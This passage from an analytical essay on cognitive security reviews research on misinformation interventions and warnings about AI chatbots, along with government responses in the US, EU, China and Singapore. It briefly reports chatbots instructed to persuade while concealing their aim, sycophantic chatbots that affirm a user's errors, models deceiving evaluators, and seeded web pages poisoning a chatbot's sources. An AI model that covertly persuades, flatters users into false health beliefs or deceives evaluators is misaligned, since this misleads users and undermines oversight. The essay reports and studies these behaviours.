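Suppose researchers show people a mixture of true and false health claims. Before a warning, people accept 70 per cent of the true claims and 40 per cent of the false ones. Afterwards, they accept 60 per cent of the true claims and 30 per cent of the false ones. Someone who looked only at the false claims would report that the warning had cut belief in them by a quarter, and would miss that belief in the true claims fell by the same 10 percentage points.

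Signal detection theory, which grew out of wartime studies of radar operators, separates the two things that could have changed. It calls accepting a true claim a *hit* and accepting a false one a *false alarm*. A function written z converts each rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 70 per cent becomes 0.524 and 40 per cent becomes −0.253. Sensitivity, or d′, measures how well people tell the claims apart, and the criterion, c, measures how reluctant they are to accept anything:

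d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Before the warning, d′ is 0.524 + 0.253, or about 0.78, and c is −½ × (0.524 − 0.253), or about −0.14. After it, the two z values are 0.253 and −0.524, so d′ is still 0.78 but c has risen to +0.14. The warning has made people more suspicious and no better at judging. A lesson that lowered belief in the false claims and left the true ones alone would look different:

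| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| After a warning that adds only suspicion | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | +0.14 |
| After a lesson that improves judgment | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |

How suspicion affects people's accuracy depends on how many of the claims they usually read are true. If 90 of every 100 are true, they judge 69 correctly before the warning and 61 after it. But in a quiz with six false claims and two true ones, their average score would rise from 5.0 to 5.4 out of eight. Researchers who use mostly false claims in a test can therefore mistake greater distrust for a better ability to tell true claims from false ones.

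The gap between the two acceptance rates can grow even when people get no better at telling true claims from false ones. Suppose people start by accepting 95 per cent of true claims and 50 per cent of false ones, then become more suspicious of all claims. Their acceptance rates might fall to 84 and 26 per cent. The gap grows from 45 points to 58, although d′ stays at about 1.64, because belief in the true claims began so near the top of the scale. Many researchers therefore use a related measure, the area under the curve, which is the chance that someone rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 50 per cent is equivalent to guessing.

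### Inoculation

Inoculation, or prebunking, exposes people to a weakened form of manipulation in the hope that they will resist the real thing. In the browser game *Bad News*, which over a million people have played, players win followers by spreading misinformation and learn six manipulation techniques, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tried to reach more people with five short videos about common techniques.

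Early evaluations of *Bad News* reported that players rated fake headlines as less reliable after playing. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. When the true and fake items were comparable, players became more inclined to call everything false but no better at telling true from fake, as in the worked example.

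One large study from India stood out, with a gain in discrimination of 0.45 standard deviations. But all its participants saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) repeated the experiment with 150 Indian participants and swapped the sets for half of them. Neither discrimination nor suspicion changed. The sample was large enough to detect a moderate benefit but could easily have missed a very small one, and the paper's table of earlier work includes a few gains. In one experiment, people who played the game and then did exercises with feedback improved slightly, while people who only played did not.

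Inoculation researchers have responded with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable information from misinformation without making them more suspicious overall. This directly contradicts the earlier reanalysis, which also used signal detection theory.

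Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds the new result fairly persuasive but points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If the false items shared some unrealistic giveaway, people could learn to spot the giveaway, and more such experiments would not help. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* explains that the choice of items can also make added suspicion alone look like a benefit, if people initially believe the false items and doubt the true ones.

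Other studies have found modest gains. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a systematic review, found that people's choices about what to share improved by an average of 0.18 standard deviations, and that their willingness to share accurate information rose slightly. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, a treatment that focused on accuracy made people slightly better at recognising false arguments for delaying climate action. It had no meaningful effect on their judgments of true statements, which a defence should leave intact, but the analysis was exploratory.

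Inoculation probably improves discernment a little, at least for material that uses the techniques people have learned to recognise. This seriously limits its value against chatbots, which persuade mainly by supplying facts and reasons. Someone trained to notice outrage and fake experts would find little to object to in a polite, well-organised answer about herbs.

### Tips, fact-checks and corrections

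*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested three common responses to misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw realistic social media posts containing a fact-check, media-literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, then rated several true and false political claims. In the United States and Poland, most of these posts lowered belief in both the false claims and the true ones. In Hong Kong, the effects were in the same direction but too small to distinguish from chance.

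The researchers also designed gentler versions. One fact-check focused on the claim instead of blaming the politician who made it, and one set of tips was about spotting bias instead of fake news. These did no better in almost every comparison. When the researchers surveyed the Americans again a week later, both the benefit and the harm had disappeared. A single post therefore seems unlikely to make anyone cynical for long, but it also offers little lasting protection. The experiment did not test the effect of seeing such posts for years.

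Corrections have an advantage over general warnings because they can give a reason to reject one claim without casting doubt on related ones. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, which combined results from 27,996 people, found a small average effect of 0.16 standard deviations. It estimated that treatments could have about twice that effect if they followed several recommended practices, such as checking specific claims and tailoring the content to what people believe. The AI dialogues that reduced belief in conspiracies used both of these practices.

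Researchers disagree more about whether corrections work for science misinformation. Butler and colleagues argued that they do, and Chan and Albarracin (2025) responded in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defending the meta-analysis that had prompted the dispute. Ana's mistake is about science, so a leaflet about herbs might not correct it.

### A three-minute lesson for AI users

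Advocates of cognitive security often want to train people who use AI. Aydin (2025), in *Think First, Verify Always*, calls these users "Firewall Zero". His three-minute lesson tells them to reason for themselves before relying on AI and to check important information with an independent source. In a trial with 151 American adults, 76 took this lesson and the other 75 took one of the same length on passwords, software updates and backups. Both groups then answered 18 questions.

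People who took the lesson scored 65.3 per cent on average, compared with 57.4 per cent for the others. The reported gain of 7.87 per cent is a difference in percentage points, or between one and two more correct answers, and is unlikely to be due to chance. But people answered the questions straight after the lesson, and the questions were about what they would do, so the trial does not show that anyone behaved differently later. Participants also did not have to resist a persuasive chatbot during the trial.

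Some questions closely followed the lesson, which advised people to confirm urgent requests through a different channel. Afterwards, 80 per cent of them chose to check with the chief executive about an email asking for gift cards, compared with 65 per cent of the control group. This advice is useful and might have prevented a fraud like the one at Arup. But the result shows that people remembered an instruction they had just read, which is easier than applying it months later to a convincing video call.

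The paper's most striking figure, a 44 per cent improvement in ethical decisions, comes from one question. In it, human resources staff want to publish the names of eight employees who seem likely to click on phishing emails, and participants choose up to two ethical responses. Of those who took the lesson, 52 per cent gave an approved answer, compared with 36 per cent of those who didn't. The lesson had specifically told people to consider privacy and consent.

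The trial also doesn't separate discernment from suspicion. One group of five questions paired statements with images of their sources, and in at least three of them the statement contradicted the source. For instance, one statement put Americans' use of digital devices at 7.5 hours a day, but the source gave a figure of more than eight. Someone who had only become more inclined to reject statements could have scored better on these questions. Aydin (2025), in *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence*, later described the result as a 7.9 per cent improvement in cognitive security, which is a much stronger claim than a quiz can support.

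### Labels and warnings on chatbots

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. The week before, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested how much this protects people. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that supported a policy. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw that notice together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend and an order to conceal its aim.

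| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, although nearly everyone remembered it. At least 98 per cent of people in each group, including those who saw no label, said they had been talking to an AI, so the label added no new information. A label might matter more on a forum like the one in the Zurich experiment, where users thought the AI was a person. Even then, its effect on persuasion may be small. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier work in which AI dialogues were about as persuasive when people thought they were talking to a human.

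Disclosing the instructions halved the effect without driving people away. People who saw the disclosure wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no label, and they argued back more. They also thought worse of the campaign and favoured heavier penalties for it. This seems fair, since the disclosure revealed an order to deceive them. An honest campaign might lose less from disclosure. The study can't show which part of the disclosure mattered most.

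A warning can work without any information about the particular chatbot. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some people that language models can sound confident, can be prompted to persuade, and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in political attitudes by about 48 per cent. The average reduction was only about two points on a 100-point scale, because the conversations changed attitudes little even without a warning. Adding information about which side the model would argue for had no clear further benefit.

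General trust in AI hardly fell, which Orchinik and Rand take as a sign that the warning was fairly specific. But every chatbot in the experiments was trying to persuade, so the results don't show how people would respond to an honest one after the warning. The topics were political ones with reasonable arguments on both sides, so a smaller change in attitude did not necessarily make people's views more accurate. If Ana read the same warning and her chatbot then correctly advised her to keep taking her tablets, she might discount that advice by half too. Orchinik and Rand say future work should test the effect on helpful persuasion.

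The two kinds of notice suit different versions of her story. If the pharmacy chain has steered the chatbot, she would learn what she needs to know from a disclosure of its instructions. But the chain would have to write the disclosure honestly, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such statements to be binding and open to audit. If someone has seeded the web with false articles, the chain doesn't know about them and has no hidden purpose to disclose. If the chatbot is merely agreeable, it has no persuasive instructions, and a truthful disclosure of this might wrongly reassure her.

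### The same lesson for people and for machines

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to teach people about manipulation without making them cynical. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, they identified persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65 per cent of the claims. Conspiracy theories tended to appear with fear and fabricated information. The researchers turned these patterns into a briefing and added a reminder that a persuasive technique does not by itself make a claim false.

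In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned 749 American adults to a full briefing or one of four alternatives, including no briefing, and asked them to rate how believable 20 claims were on a seven-point scale. The full briefing widened the average gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, which was not statistically significant. The gain was 0.42 points on claims about unfamiliar subjects and close to zero on familiar ones. Belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups. A secondary analysis found that the chance of rating a true claim above a false one rose from 76 to 80 per cent.

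This result is modest but relevant to Ana, who knows little about the herb and would get no help from a briefing that worked only on familiar subjects. However, all the false claims came from an AI, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources, so people may have noticed differences in style as well as the strategies.

The same briefing worked much better on a language model. Guo and colleagues gave it to GPT-4o-mini, which played the part of various American adults and rated claims about events after its training. The gap between its ratings of true and false claims grew from 0.77 points to 2.06, with true claims rated more believable than before and false ones less so. A chatbot with such a briefing could examine an article about herbs before repeating it, without Ana having to take a lesson herself.

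The reminder was essential for another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the model learned the strategies without the reminder, its gap fell from 0.88 to 0.44 because it began to doubt true claims. With the reminder, the gap rose to 1.96. Machines can therefore become indiscriminately suspicious too, and a developer who counted only the falsehoods a model rejected could miss this. Aydin's instructions to models also had mixed results. They backfired on planted falsehoods but almost eliminated another fault, in which a model adopts a false identity.

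### What alarm does

Defenders also influence people when they describe the threat. In *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024) gave about 600 Americans an alarming article about disinformation. A second group read a balanced article that also explained the limits of disinformation's reach and effects, and a third read nothing. The alarming article cited real studies and contained nothing false, but it was one-sided, like a chatbot's case, because it left out those limits.

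Readers of the alarming article saw disinformation as a greater danger, were less satisfied with the state of democracy and gave more support to highly restrictive regulation of online speech. The balanced article lowered readers' sense of danger and did not increase support for restrictions. Neither article changed support for democracy as a system. The effects were small, but they came from a single short article read by people who were already very worried. The experiment is a small piece of evidence for securitisation theorists' claim that naming a threat makes an audience readier to accept unusual measures.

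The evidence on trust in accurate news is less uniform. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch review several studies in which warnings about disinformation made people rate information as less credible, whether or not it was true. Some of these studies also found lower trust in the news media. Hoes and colleagues ran experiments in which one of the treatments was news coverage of misinformation. Belief in true claims fell in two countries, but trust in journalists and other institutions mostly did not. People may become warier of individual claims well before they lose trust in the institutions behind them.

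People are alarmed about misinformation partly because they think others are easily fooled. *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible* (Altay and Acerbi, 2023) based this conclusion on surveys in Britain and the United States. In Germany, *Support for misinformation regulation on social media* found that support for regulation depended on how harmful people thought misinformation was, not on how common they thought it was. A security campaign that dwells on the weaknesses of the human mind could easily make people see others as more gullible and misinformation as more harmful. This doesn't justify hiding a real threat. The balanced article shows that people can learn about one without becoming more willing to restrict speech.

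### Defences that hold up

Among measures aimed at people, the specific ones have the best support: corrections of particular claims, disclosures of particular instructions, and practice with feedback that shows people when they have wrongly rejected something true. General warnings are easy to add and can clearly reduce persuasion, but developers should not use them widely until someone has tested them on chatbots that are telling the truth.

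A further advantage of measures that act on the system is that they do not depend on a tired person remembering a lesson. For example, Costello and colleagues tested an instruction to use only accurate arguments, and it hardly weakened honest persuasion. Similarly, an auditor can remove a dishonest line from the pharmacy's system prompt and leave the rest of the chatbot's advice intact. But the people who run the system have to want these changes or be obliged to make them. A filter on sources can also wrongly exclude good information without Ana ever seeing it, so developers need to test the filter on true articles as well as false ones.

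Some designs fall between the two approaches. *AI Watchdog* (2026) and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) propose interfaces that point out manipulative tactics during a conversation. These alerts could be more useful than a general warning because they would appear at the relevant moment, but they would still rely on the user to act. In computer security, people who see the same warning repeatedly stop noticing it, and the same could happen here. False alarms, which are also a problem for company-wide monitoring, would give people a good reason to ignore the alerts.

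The agreeable chatbot is the hardest case for measures aimed at the user. None of the trials of warnings or lessons used a chatbot that merely agreed with people, so their results may not carry over. A warning about persuasion prepares Ana to resist someone else's opinion, but this chatbot repeats her own. She would have to distrust being told she was right when she is tired and wants an easier treatment. It seems more promising to train the model to disagree when the evidence is against her, then check that it still agrees when she is right.

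## What governments did when they treated beliefs as a security matter

A developer can choose which user beliefs to train its chatbot to correct, but governments have their own views and can fine or block companies that ignore them. Critics of the security framing fear that officials who see beliefs as something to defend will end up censoring their own citizens. The United States, Europe, China and Singapore have all treated false or hostile information as a security matter, so their records allow a rough test of that fear.

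A government can restrict claims that are false or harmful, which is a content rule, or restrict how people spread claims, for instance through fake accounts or with a hidden sponsor, which is a conduct rule. A supplement maker whose website poses as an independent health magazine breaks a conduct rule even if every article is accurate. Ana's friend, who sincerely tells people online that herbs can replace tablets, could break only a content rule.

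### American "cognitive infrastructure"

In January 2017, after Russia's interference in the presidential election, the Department of Homeland Security declared election systems critical infrastructure, like dams and power grids. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created the following year, took over their protection. This meant protecting voting machines and databases, but a false post about polling hours can also keep people from voting. When state and local officials complained about posts around the 2020 election, CISA forwarded the posts to social media companies, a practice it called switchboarding.

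CISA's director, Jen Easterly, described the work more grandly in November 2021, when she said that "the most critical infrastructure is our cognitive infrastructure" and that she planned to expand the team, according to The Hill's *Cyber agency beefing up disinformation, misinformation team*. Three months later, CISA (2022) warned companies about foreign campaigns that use misinformation, disinformation and "malinformation" to undermine trust and amplify division. CISA used "malinformation" to mean facts taken out of context to mislead or harm. Although the warning was about foreign campaigns, the term could easily stretch to an American who accurately reports a faulty voting machine and draws too broad a conclusion from it.

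CISA had no legal power to remove posts, and it stated this in its emails to the companies. In June 2023, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee still called it the "nerve center" of federal censorship. They accused it of turning from foreign threats to Americans' speech, using outside groups to do what the Constitution forbade it to do itself, and trying to hide this after people objected. CISA replied that it had never censored anyone or helped others do so. It had passed on complaints, left the companies to apply their own rules, and stopped forwarding posts before the 2022 midterm elections.

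The committee was right that a cybersecurity agency had become involved in domestic speech, but its evidence that companies obeyed the agency was weaker. The Election Integrity Partnership, a group of researchers that worked with CISA, also reported posts to platforms in 2020. The platforms acted on 35 per cent of the links it reported and removed 13 per cent, so they were not simply taking orders. However, platforms may take a report from a federal agency more seriously than one from a university.

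Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued over pressure that several parts of the government had put on social media companies, much of it about Covid-19. Just Security's *Unpacking the Supreme Court's Punt on Alleged Government 'Coercion'* summarises their claim as a sprawling campaign to threaten the companies. In September 2023 a federal appeals court left CISA out of an order restricting such pressure, but the same judges added it a month later.

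In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case (SCOTUSblog, *Murthy v. Missouri*). Justice Amy Coney Barrett found no "concrete link" between what officials did and the restrictions the plaintiffs complained of (Howe, *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation*). Platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts. Because it ruled on standing, the Court never decided whether officials had coerced anyone. Calvert (2024), in *Reflections on Murthy v. Missouri*, calls the ruling a missed opportunity to clarify the law on "jawboning", or informal government pressure on private companies. Nora Benavidez of the advocacy group Free Press argued that officials should be able to give companies facts about foreign interference and threats of violence.

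Elections then changed more than the courts had. In December 2024 Congress let the State Department's Global Engagement Center expire. Its job was to counter foreign propaganda, but Republicans objected that it had funded a British group whose ratings steered advertisers away from conservative American news sites. In 2025 the Trump administration closed the center's successor, disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and ended CISA's work on misinformation. That August it announced that it would fold the Foreign Malign Influence Center into other intelligence offices. Most of these units were meant to counter foreign operations, so a backlash against domestic censorship also removed defences that could have worked without censoring Americans.

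The lawsuit ended in March 2026 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, the decree bars CISA, the Surgeon General and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from threatening social media companies with punishment unless they suppress protected speech. The agencies also may not direct or veto the companies' decisions, but they may still share information and call a post false. Particle News reports that the decree lasts ten years, covers only five platforms, and protects only the individual plaintiffs and officials of the two states. Under these terms, CISA could probably resume forwarding complaints if it made no threats, though it has dismantled the team that forwarded them.

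The government admitted no wrongdoing in the Missouri v. Biden settlement, although *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (Office of Senator Eric Schmitt, 2026) presented it as a conclusion that the government had censored Americans. By the time of the settlement, neither side wanted to defend the Biden administration, whose conduct President Trump had condemned on his first day back in office. In May, the government settled a similar case brought by Alex Berenson, a writer critical of Covid vaccines (US Department of Justice, 2026). These settlements are good evidence of current policy but not of what happened in 2020 and 2021.

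### Europe's focus on foreign conduct

The European Union had learned by 2018 how easily judging individual claims can go wrong. Its EUvsDisinfo project, which catalogues pro-Kremlin claims, had listed articles from three Dutch news outlets as disinformation. The outlets sued, and the project withdrew the entries. The EU's diplomatic service now prefers the term "foreign information manipulation and interference", which it defines as mostly legal behaviour that is manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and that threatens, or could harm, values, procedures and political processes. This lets investigators look for cloned newspaper websites or networks of false accounts without ruling on every claim. But "could harm values" is vague enough to describe much of ordinary politics, and the definition also covers proxies inside Europe.

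France's VIGINUM, set up in 2021 under the prime minister's office, works within a tighter definition. To qualify, an operation must involve a foreign actor, spread claims artificially and on a large scale, and threaten the nation's fundamental interests. The claims must also be plainly inaccurate or misleading, so VIGINUM does judge content, but only alongside the other criteria. It may study only publicly accessible material and cannot order anyone to remove a post. An ethics committee led by a senior administrative judge reviews its work. Its main power is to publish what it finds, as it did with the Pravda network.

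In May 2025 VIGINUM reported on 77 operations by Storm-1516, the group that researchers later linked to the Talarico video. The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, took the report as evidence that Europe was under "sustained cognitive attack". But the count doesn't show how many of the operations succeeded, and exposing some of them may help the attacker. A 2025 study for Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency found that a Russian contractor, the Social Design Agency, treated Western coverage of its campaigns as proof of their success. VIGINUM's independence is also open to question, since the prime minister's staff could publicise an operation when it suits them.

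When France did block speech, it used another power. During riots in New Caledonia in May 2024, the government blocked TikTok across the territory for two weeks. Officials initially cited foreign disinformation as well as the app's use by rioters. An urgent appeal failed, and France's highest administrative court did not rule the block unlawful until April 2025. The court accepted that a government might block a platform in exceptional circumstances, but objected that this block was total, indefinite and imposed without first looking for a milder measure. That reasoning is close to the strict proportionality Lahmann and colleagues call for, but the ruling came ten months after the block had ended.

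The EU has also gone well beyond exposing covert behaviour. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik. That July, its General Court upheld the ban on RT France as temporary and proportionate. Neither broadcaster had hidden its identity, and the ban covered their accurate reports as well as their false ones. In December 2025 the EU also sanctioned Jacques Baud, a retired Swiss colonel living in Brussels. It called him a mouthpiece for pro-Russian propaganda and cited his claim that Ukraine had brought about its own invasion. A person can make that claim openly and sincerely, so it is hard to describe the sanctions as a limit on conduct alone.

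Romania took the most drastic step in December 2024, when its Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election. The president had declassified intelligence about a coordinated TikTok campaign for the winner, Călin Georgescu, and the documents compared the campaign to Russian methods. Journalists at the Romanian outlet Snoop then reported that a governing party had paid for a campaign that ended up promoting him. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone, because voters cannot check it. Foreign interference may still have occurred, but in a case like this, investigators who expect a foreign enemy can overlook a domestic cause.

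In *Smoke and Mirrors*, a brief for the EU Institute for Security Studies, Catena, Ditrych and Kovalčíková (2025) argue that Europe should go further and adopt cognitive security as a policy. They propose mandatory assessments of cognitive threats, a scientific advisory group of civilians and soldiers, and rapid-response teams for particular campaigns. They also recommend a test for illegitimate influence that looks for deception about sources or purpose, intent to harm, disruption out of proportion to any benefit, and covert interference meant to destabilise society. The supplement maker in the seeded web would meet the condition on deception but probably not the one on covert interference. That seems right, because its fraud is a matter for a consumer regulator. The agreeable chatbot would meet neither condition.

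The proposal has been gaining ground. The EUISS tied it to the European Democracy Shield, the European Commission's November 2025 plan for protecting democracy, and *Europe's Cognitive Security* (2026) describes the EU as moving beyond a narrow concern with disinformation. Catena and colleagues say they do not want to promote a single "incontestable truth", and their longer-term recommendations include teaching critical thinking and media literacy. The risk arises when agencies move from studying adversaries' tactics to studying citizens' own biases and habits of mind. Unlike a search for fake accounts, which investigates people who have hidden something, mapping these "cognitive vulnerabilities" means studying people who have done nothing wrong.

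### China's framework and its binding rules

China's AI Safety Governance Framework comes from TC260, a standards committee that the China Media Project (2024) places under the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. The first version, from September 2024, named cognitive warfare as a risk of AI. PromptRiskDB's *Cognitive risks (Risks of usage in launching cognitive warfare)* reproduces the wording, which includes fake news, extremist content and interference in other countries' "social systems, and social order" in the danger. After the second version came out in 2025, a researcher quoted by China Daily treated "cognitive confrontation" as a familiar safety topic.

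Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) announced TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the current version, on 14 September 2026. Much of the framework would suit an AI safety team anywhere. It warns about models that deceive their evaluators, attackers who tamper with the web pages a model draws on, and human-like robots that foster emotional dependence and manipulation. Ana's seeded web is an example of the second risk. But the framework also counts it as a failure when false or biased training data leads a model to produce illegal information, and in China political opinions can be illegal.

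The framework is voluntary, though a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) expects regulators to use it as a benchmark. Since August 2023, separate binding rules have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and to avoid content that incites subversion or damages the nation's image. Services that could shape public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, identify control of politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far.

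A technical standard that TC260 issued in February 2024 shows how developers can turn such rules into tests. A company needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system and culture. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first group and at most 5 per cent of the second. This is quite good engineering because it catches a model that becomes suspicious of everything, a fault that tests of misinformation lessons often missed. The test measures how well the model separates the two groups, but the state decides which questions belong in each, so a good score is only as trustworthy as those decisions.

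China does try to prevent harms that Western users would recognise. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration proposed rules that would forbid chatbots with human-like personalities from emotionally manipulating users and require them to remind users to take a break after two hours. These rules might help a user with a delusion like Allan Brooks's. But China has no independent court or free press to stop the same regulator from treating criticism of the government as another harm to the user.

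### Singapore's falsehoods law

Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act, in force since October 2019, is the clearest example of a content rule in a country with functioning courts. Any minister may act against a false statement of fact when that serves the public interest, which includes security, public health, elections and preventing a loss of confidence in the government. The minister usually orders the author or platform to attach a correction and leave the original online, but can also order the statement removed or a website blocked. People who refuse to comply risk fines or prison.

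For a mistake like Ana's, a mandatory correction has advantages. In October 2021 the health ministry used one against a website that made false claims about Covid vaccines and the drug ivermectin. Readers could see both the claim and the government's answer, and the government published its reasons. A correction like this is specific, like the fact-checks that did fairly well in experiments, and it doesn't remove claims that might turn out to be true.

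The law's early political use was less reassuring. Its first four targets, in November and December 2019, were two opposition politicians, an opposition party and a website hostile to the government. Ministers later used it against campaigners who oppose the death penalty. The government says that it corrects only facts, that critics remain free to express opinions, and that anyone can appeal. During elections, senior civil servants take over the ministers' powers. But political arguments often depend on disputed facts, such as whether unemployment among local professionals is rising, and the minister responsible for the policy rules first on those facts.

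Someone who objects to an order must first ask the minister to reconsider, then go to the High Court, and must generally comply in the meantime. In 2021 the Court of Appeal upheld the law and most of the orders it reviewed, but set aside part of one against the Singapore Democratic Party. Judges could therefore overturn at least part of an order, but this ruling came nearly two years after the order was issued.

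Singapore also has a law aimed at conduct, the Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act of 2021. In July 2024 the government used it to make five platforms block 95 accounts that had posted a burst of similar videos about Singapore's new prime minister and were linked to Guo Wengui, an exiled Chinese businessman. A coordinated network like this is a much more conventional security target than an opposition party's statistics. Yet people have less protection under this law, because appeals go to a special tribunal and the ordinary courts can review only procedure.

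### Does the framing produce the censorship?

If security language itself led to censorship, the places that use it should end up with similar results. They did not.

| Measure | Limited to covert foreign conduct? | Role of the courts | Effect on speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's forwarding of posts | No | No ruling on coercion | Disputed |
| VIGINUM's reports | Largely | No need to approve them | Exposure, no removals |
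| France's TikTok block | No | Ruled it unlawful ten months later | One platform blocked for two weeks |
| EU ban on RT and Sputnik | Foreign, but open | Upheld the RT France ban | Broadcasters banned |
| Romania's annulled election | Suspected | Ordered it | A vote cancelled |
| China's chatbot rules | No | No independent check | Broad political censorship |
| Singapore's falsehoods law | No | Review, usually after compliance | Forced corrections, some blocking |
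| Singapore's interference law | Yes | Procedure only | Accounts blocked |

Officials justified every measure in the table at least partly on security grounds, so those grounds alone cannot explain why one government published a report and another censored political opinions. The timing doesn't support that explanation well either. China had restricted political speech online for decades before anyone wrote a framework for AI, and CISA was forwarding posts before Easterly spoke of cognitive infrastructure.

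Governments also pressured speech without mentioning security. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because some chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He used the language of consumer protection, calling the answers a possible deceptive business practice. At the time, his office was still suing the federal government for pressing companies about their users' speech.

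Security language can still affect which agency handles a problem. Once elections were classed as critical infrastructure, false posts about voting looked like a problem for a cybersecurity agency, and CISA's broad terms set no obvious limit on what it could address. The language also makes speed seem more important than a hearing. France and Romania both acted within days, on evidence that the public could not properly examine. Securitisation theorists would expect this, and the evidence here supports them.

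The rival explanation, that courts, transparency and a focus on covert foreign conduct determine the outcome, fits these cases better, but not completely. Courts often ruled late, and in Romania the court itself took the extraordinary step of annulling the election. Singapore publishes its corrections and the reasons for them, yet its ministers could still use the law against their rivals. The Global Engagement Center focused on foreigners but still became entangled with American news sites. An agency's powers seem to matter at least as much as these safeguards. If VIGINUM is wrong about a campaign, the posts stay online for others to argue about, whereas a mistaken block removes the evidence that would help people object.

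These eight measures cannot show which safeguard matters most. Governments with independent courts also tend to have a free press and competitive elections, so the effects are hard to separate, and China differs from France in too many ways to isolate one. The selection is also biased, because quiet pressure that succeeds doesn't lead to a lawsuit. A government could restrict very little and still achieve nothing, and these cases don't show how many false beliefs anyone prevented, because none of the eight had a comparison group.

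### When a government asks a chatbot developer for help

Suppose a health ministry sends three requests to the company behind Ana's chatbot, all under the heading of cognitive security. In the first, the ministry supplies a list of 40 health websites that a supplement maker secretly owns. The company can check who owns the sites without relying on the ministry's medical judgment, and can then stop treating them as independent sources. This request concerns the supplement maker's conduct, and the company should generally welcome it.

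The ministry also asks that the chatbot stop telling people that herbs can replace blood-pressure tablets. This request concerns content, so the company should check the trials itself and correct the model if they support the ministry, as it would if a customer had reported the error. Finally, the ministry asks the chatbot not to mention that the tablets can cause tiredness, because patients who hear this sometimes stop taking them. The claim is true and the ministry's worry may be justified, which makes it a fair example of malinformation. The company should refuse, but it could offer to have the chatbot explain the tablets' benefits alongside the side effect and suggest that a tired patient ask her doctor about alternatives.

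Improper government pressure is harder to detect on a chatbot than on a social network. The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* could point to posts that had disappeared, but they still failed to connect the removals to an official. If a developer changes its model at a ministry's request, Ana has no deleted post to show a judge, and she never sees the answer she would otherwise have received. The American decree offers her little help because it names five social media platforms and no chatbots.

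Developers have to create the record that a court or journalist would need. They should ask officials to put requests in writing, note any mention of fines or licences, and publish what officials asked for and what changed, delaying publication if it would harm an investigation. If a country's law forces a company to withhold an answer, the company can filter it for users in that country and tell them that the law is the reason. Training the restriction into the model would also impose it on users everywhere else, who would not be told about it and could not complain to their own government because another one required it.

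## Paternalism, freedom of thought and what users want

The ministry that asked a chatbot not to mention a drug's side effect meant well, and a company could easily decide to withhold such information on its own. Philosophers call this paternalism. On Gerald Dworkin's influential definition, someone acts paternalistically when he interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, only because he thinks it will be good for her. Seatbelt laws are the usual example, whereas drunk-driving laws aren't paternalistic because they mainly protect other people.

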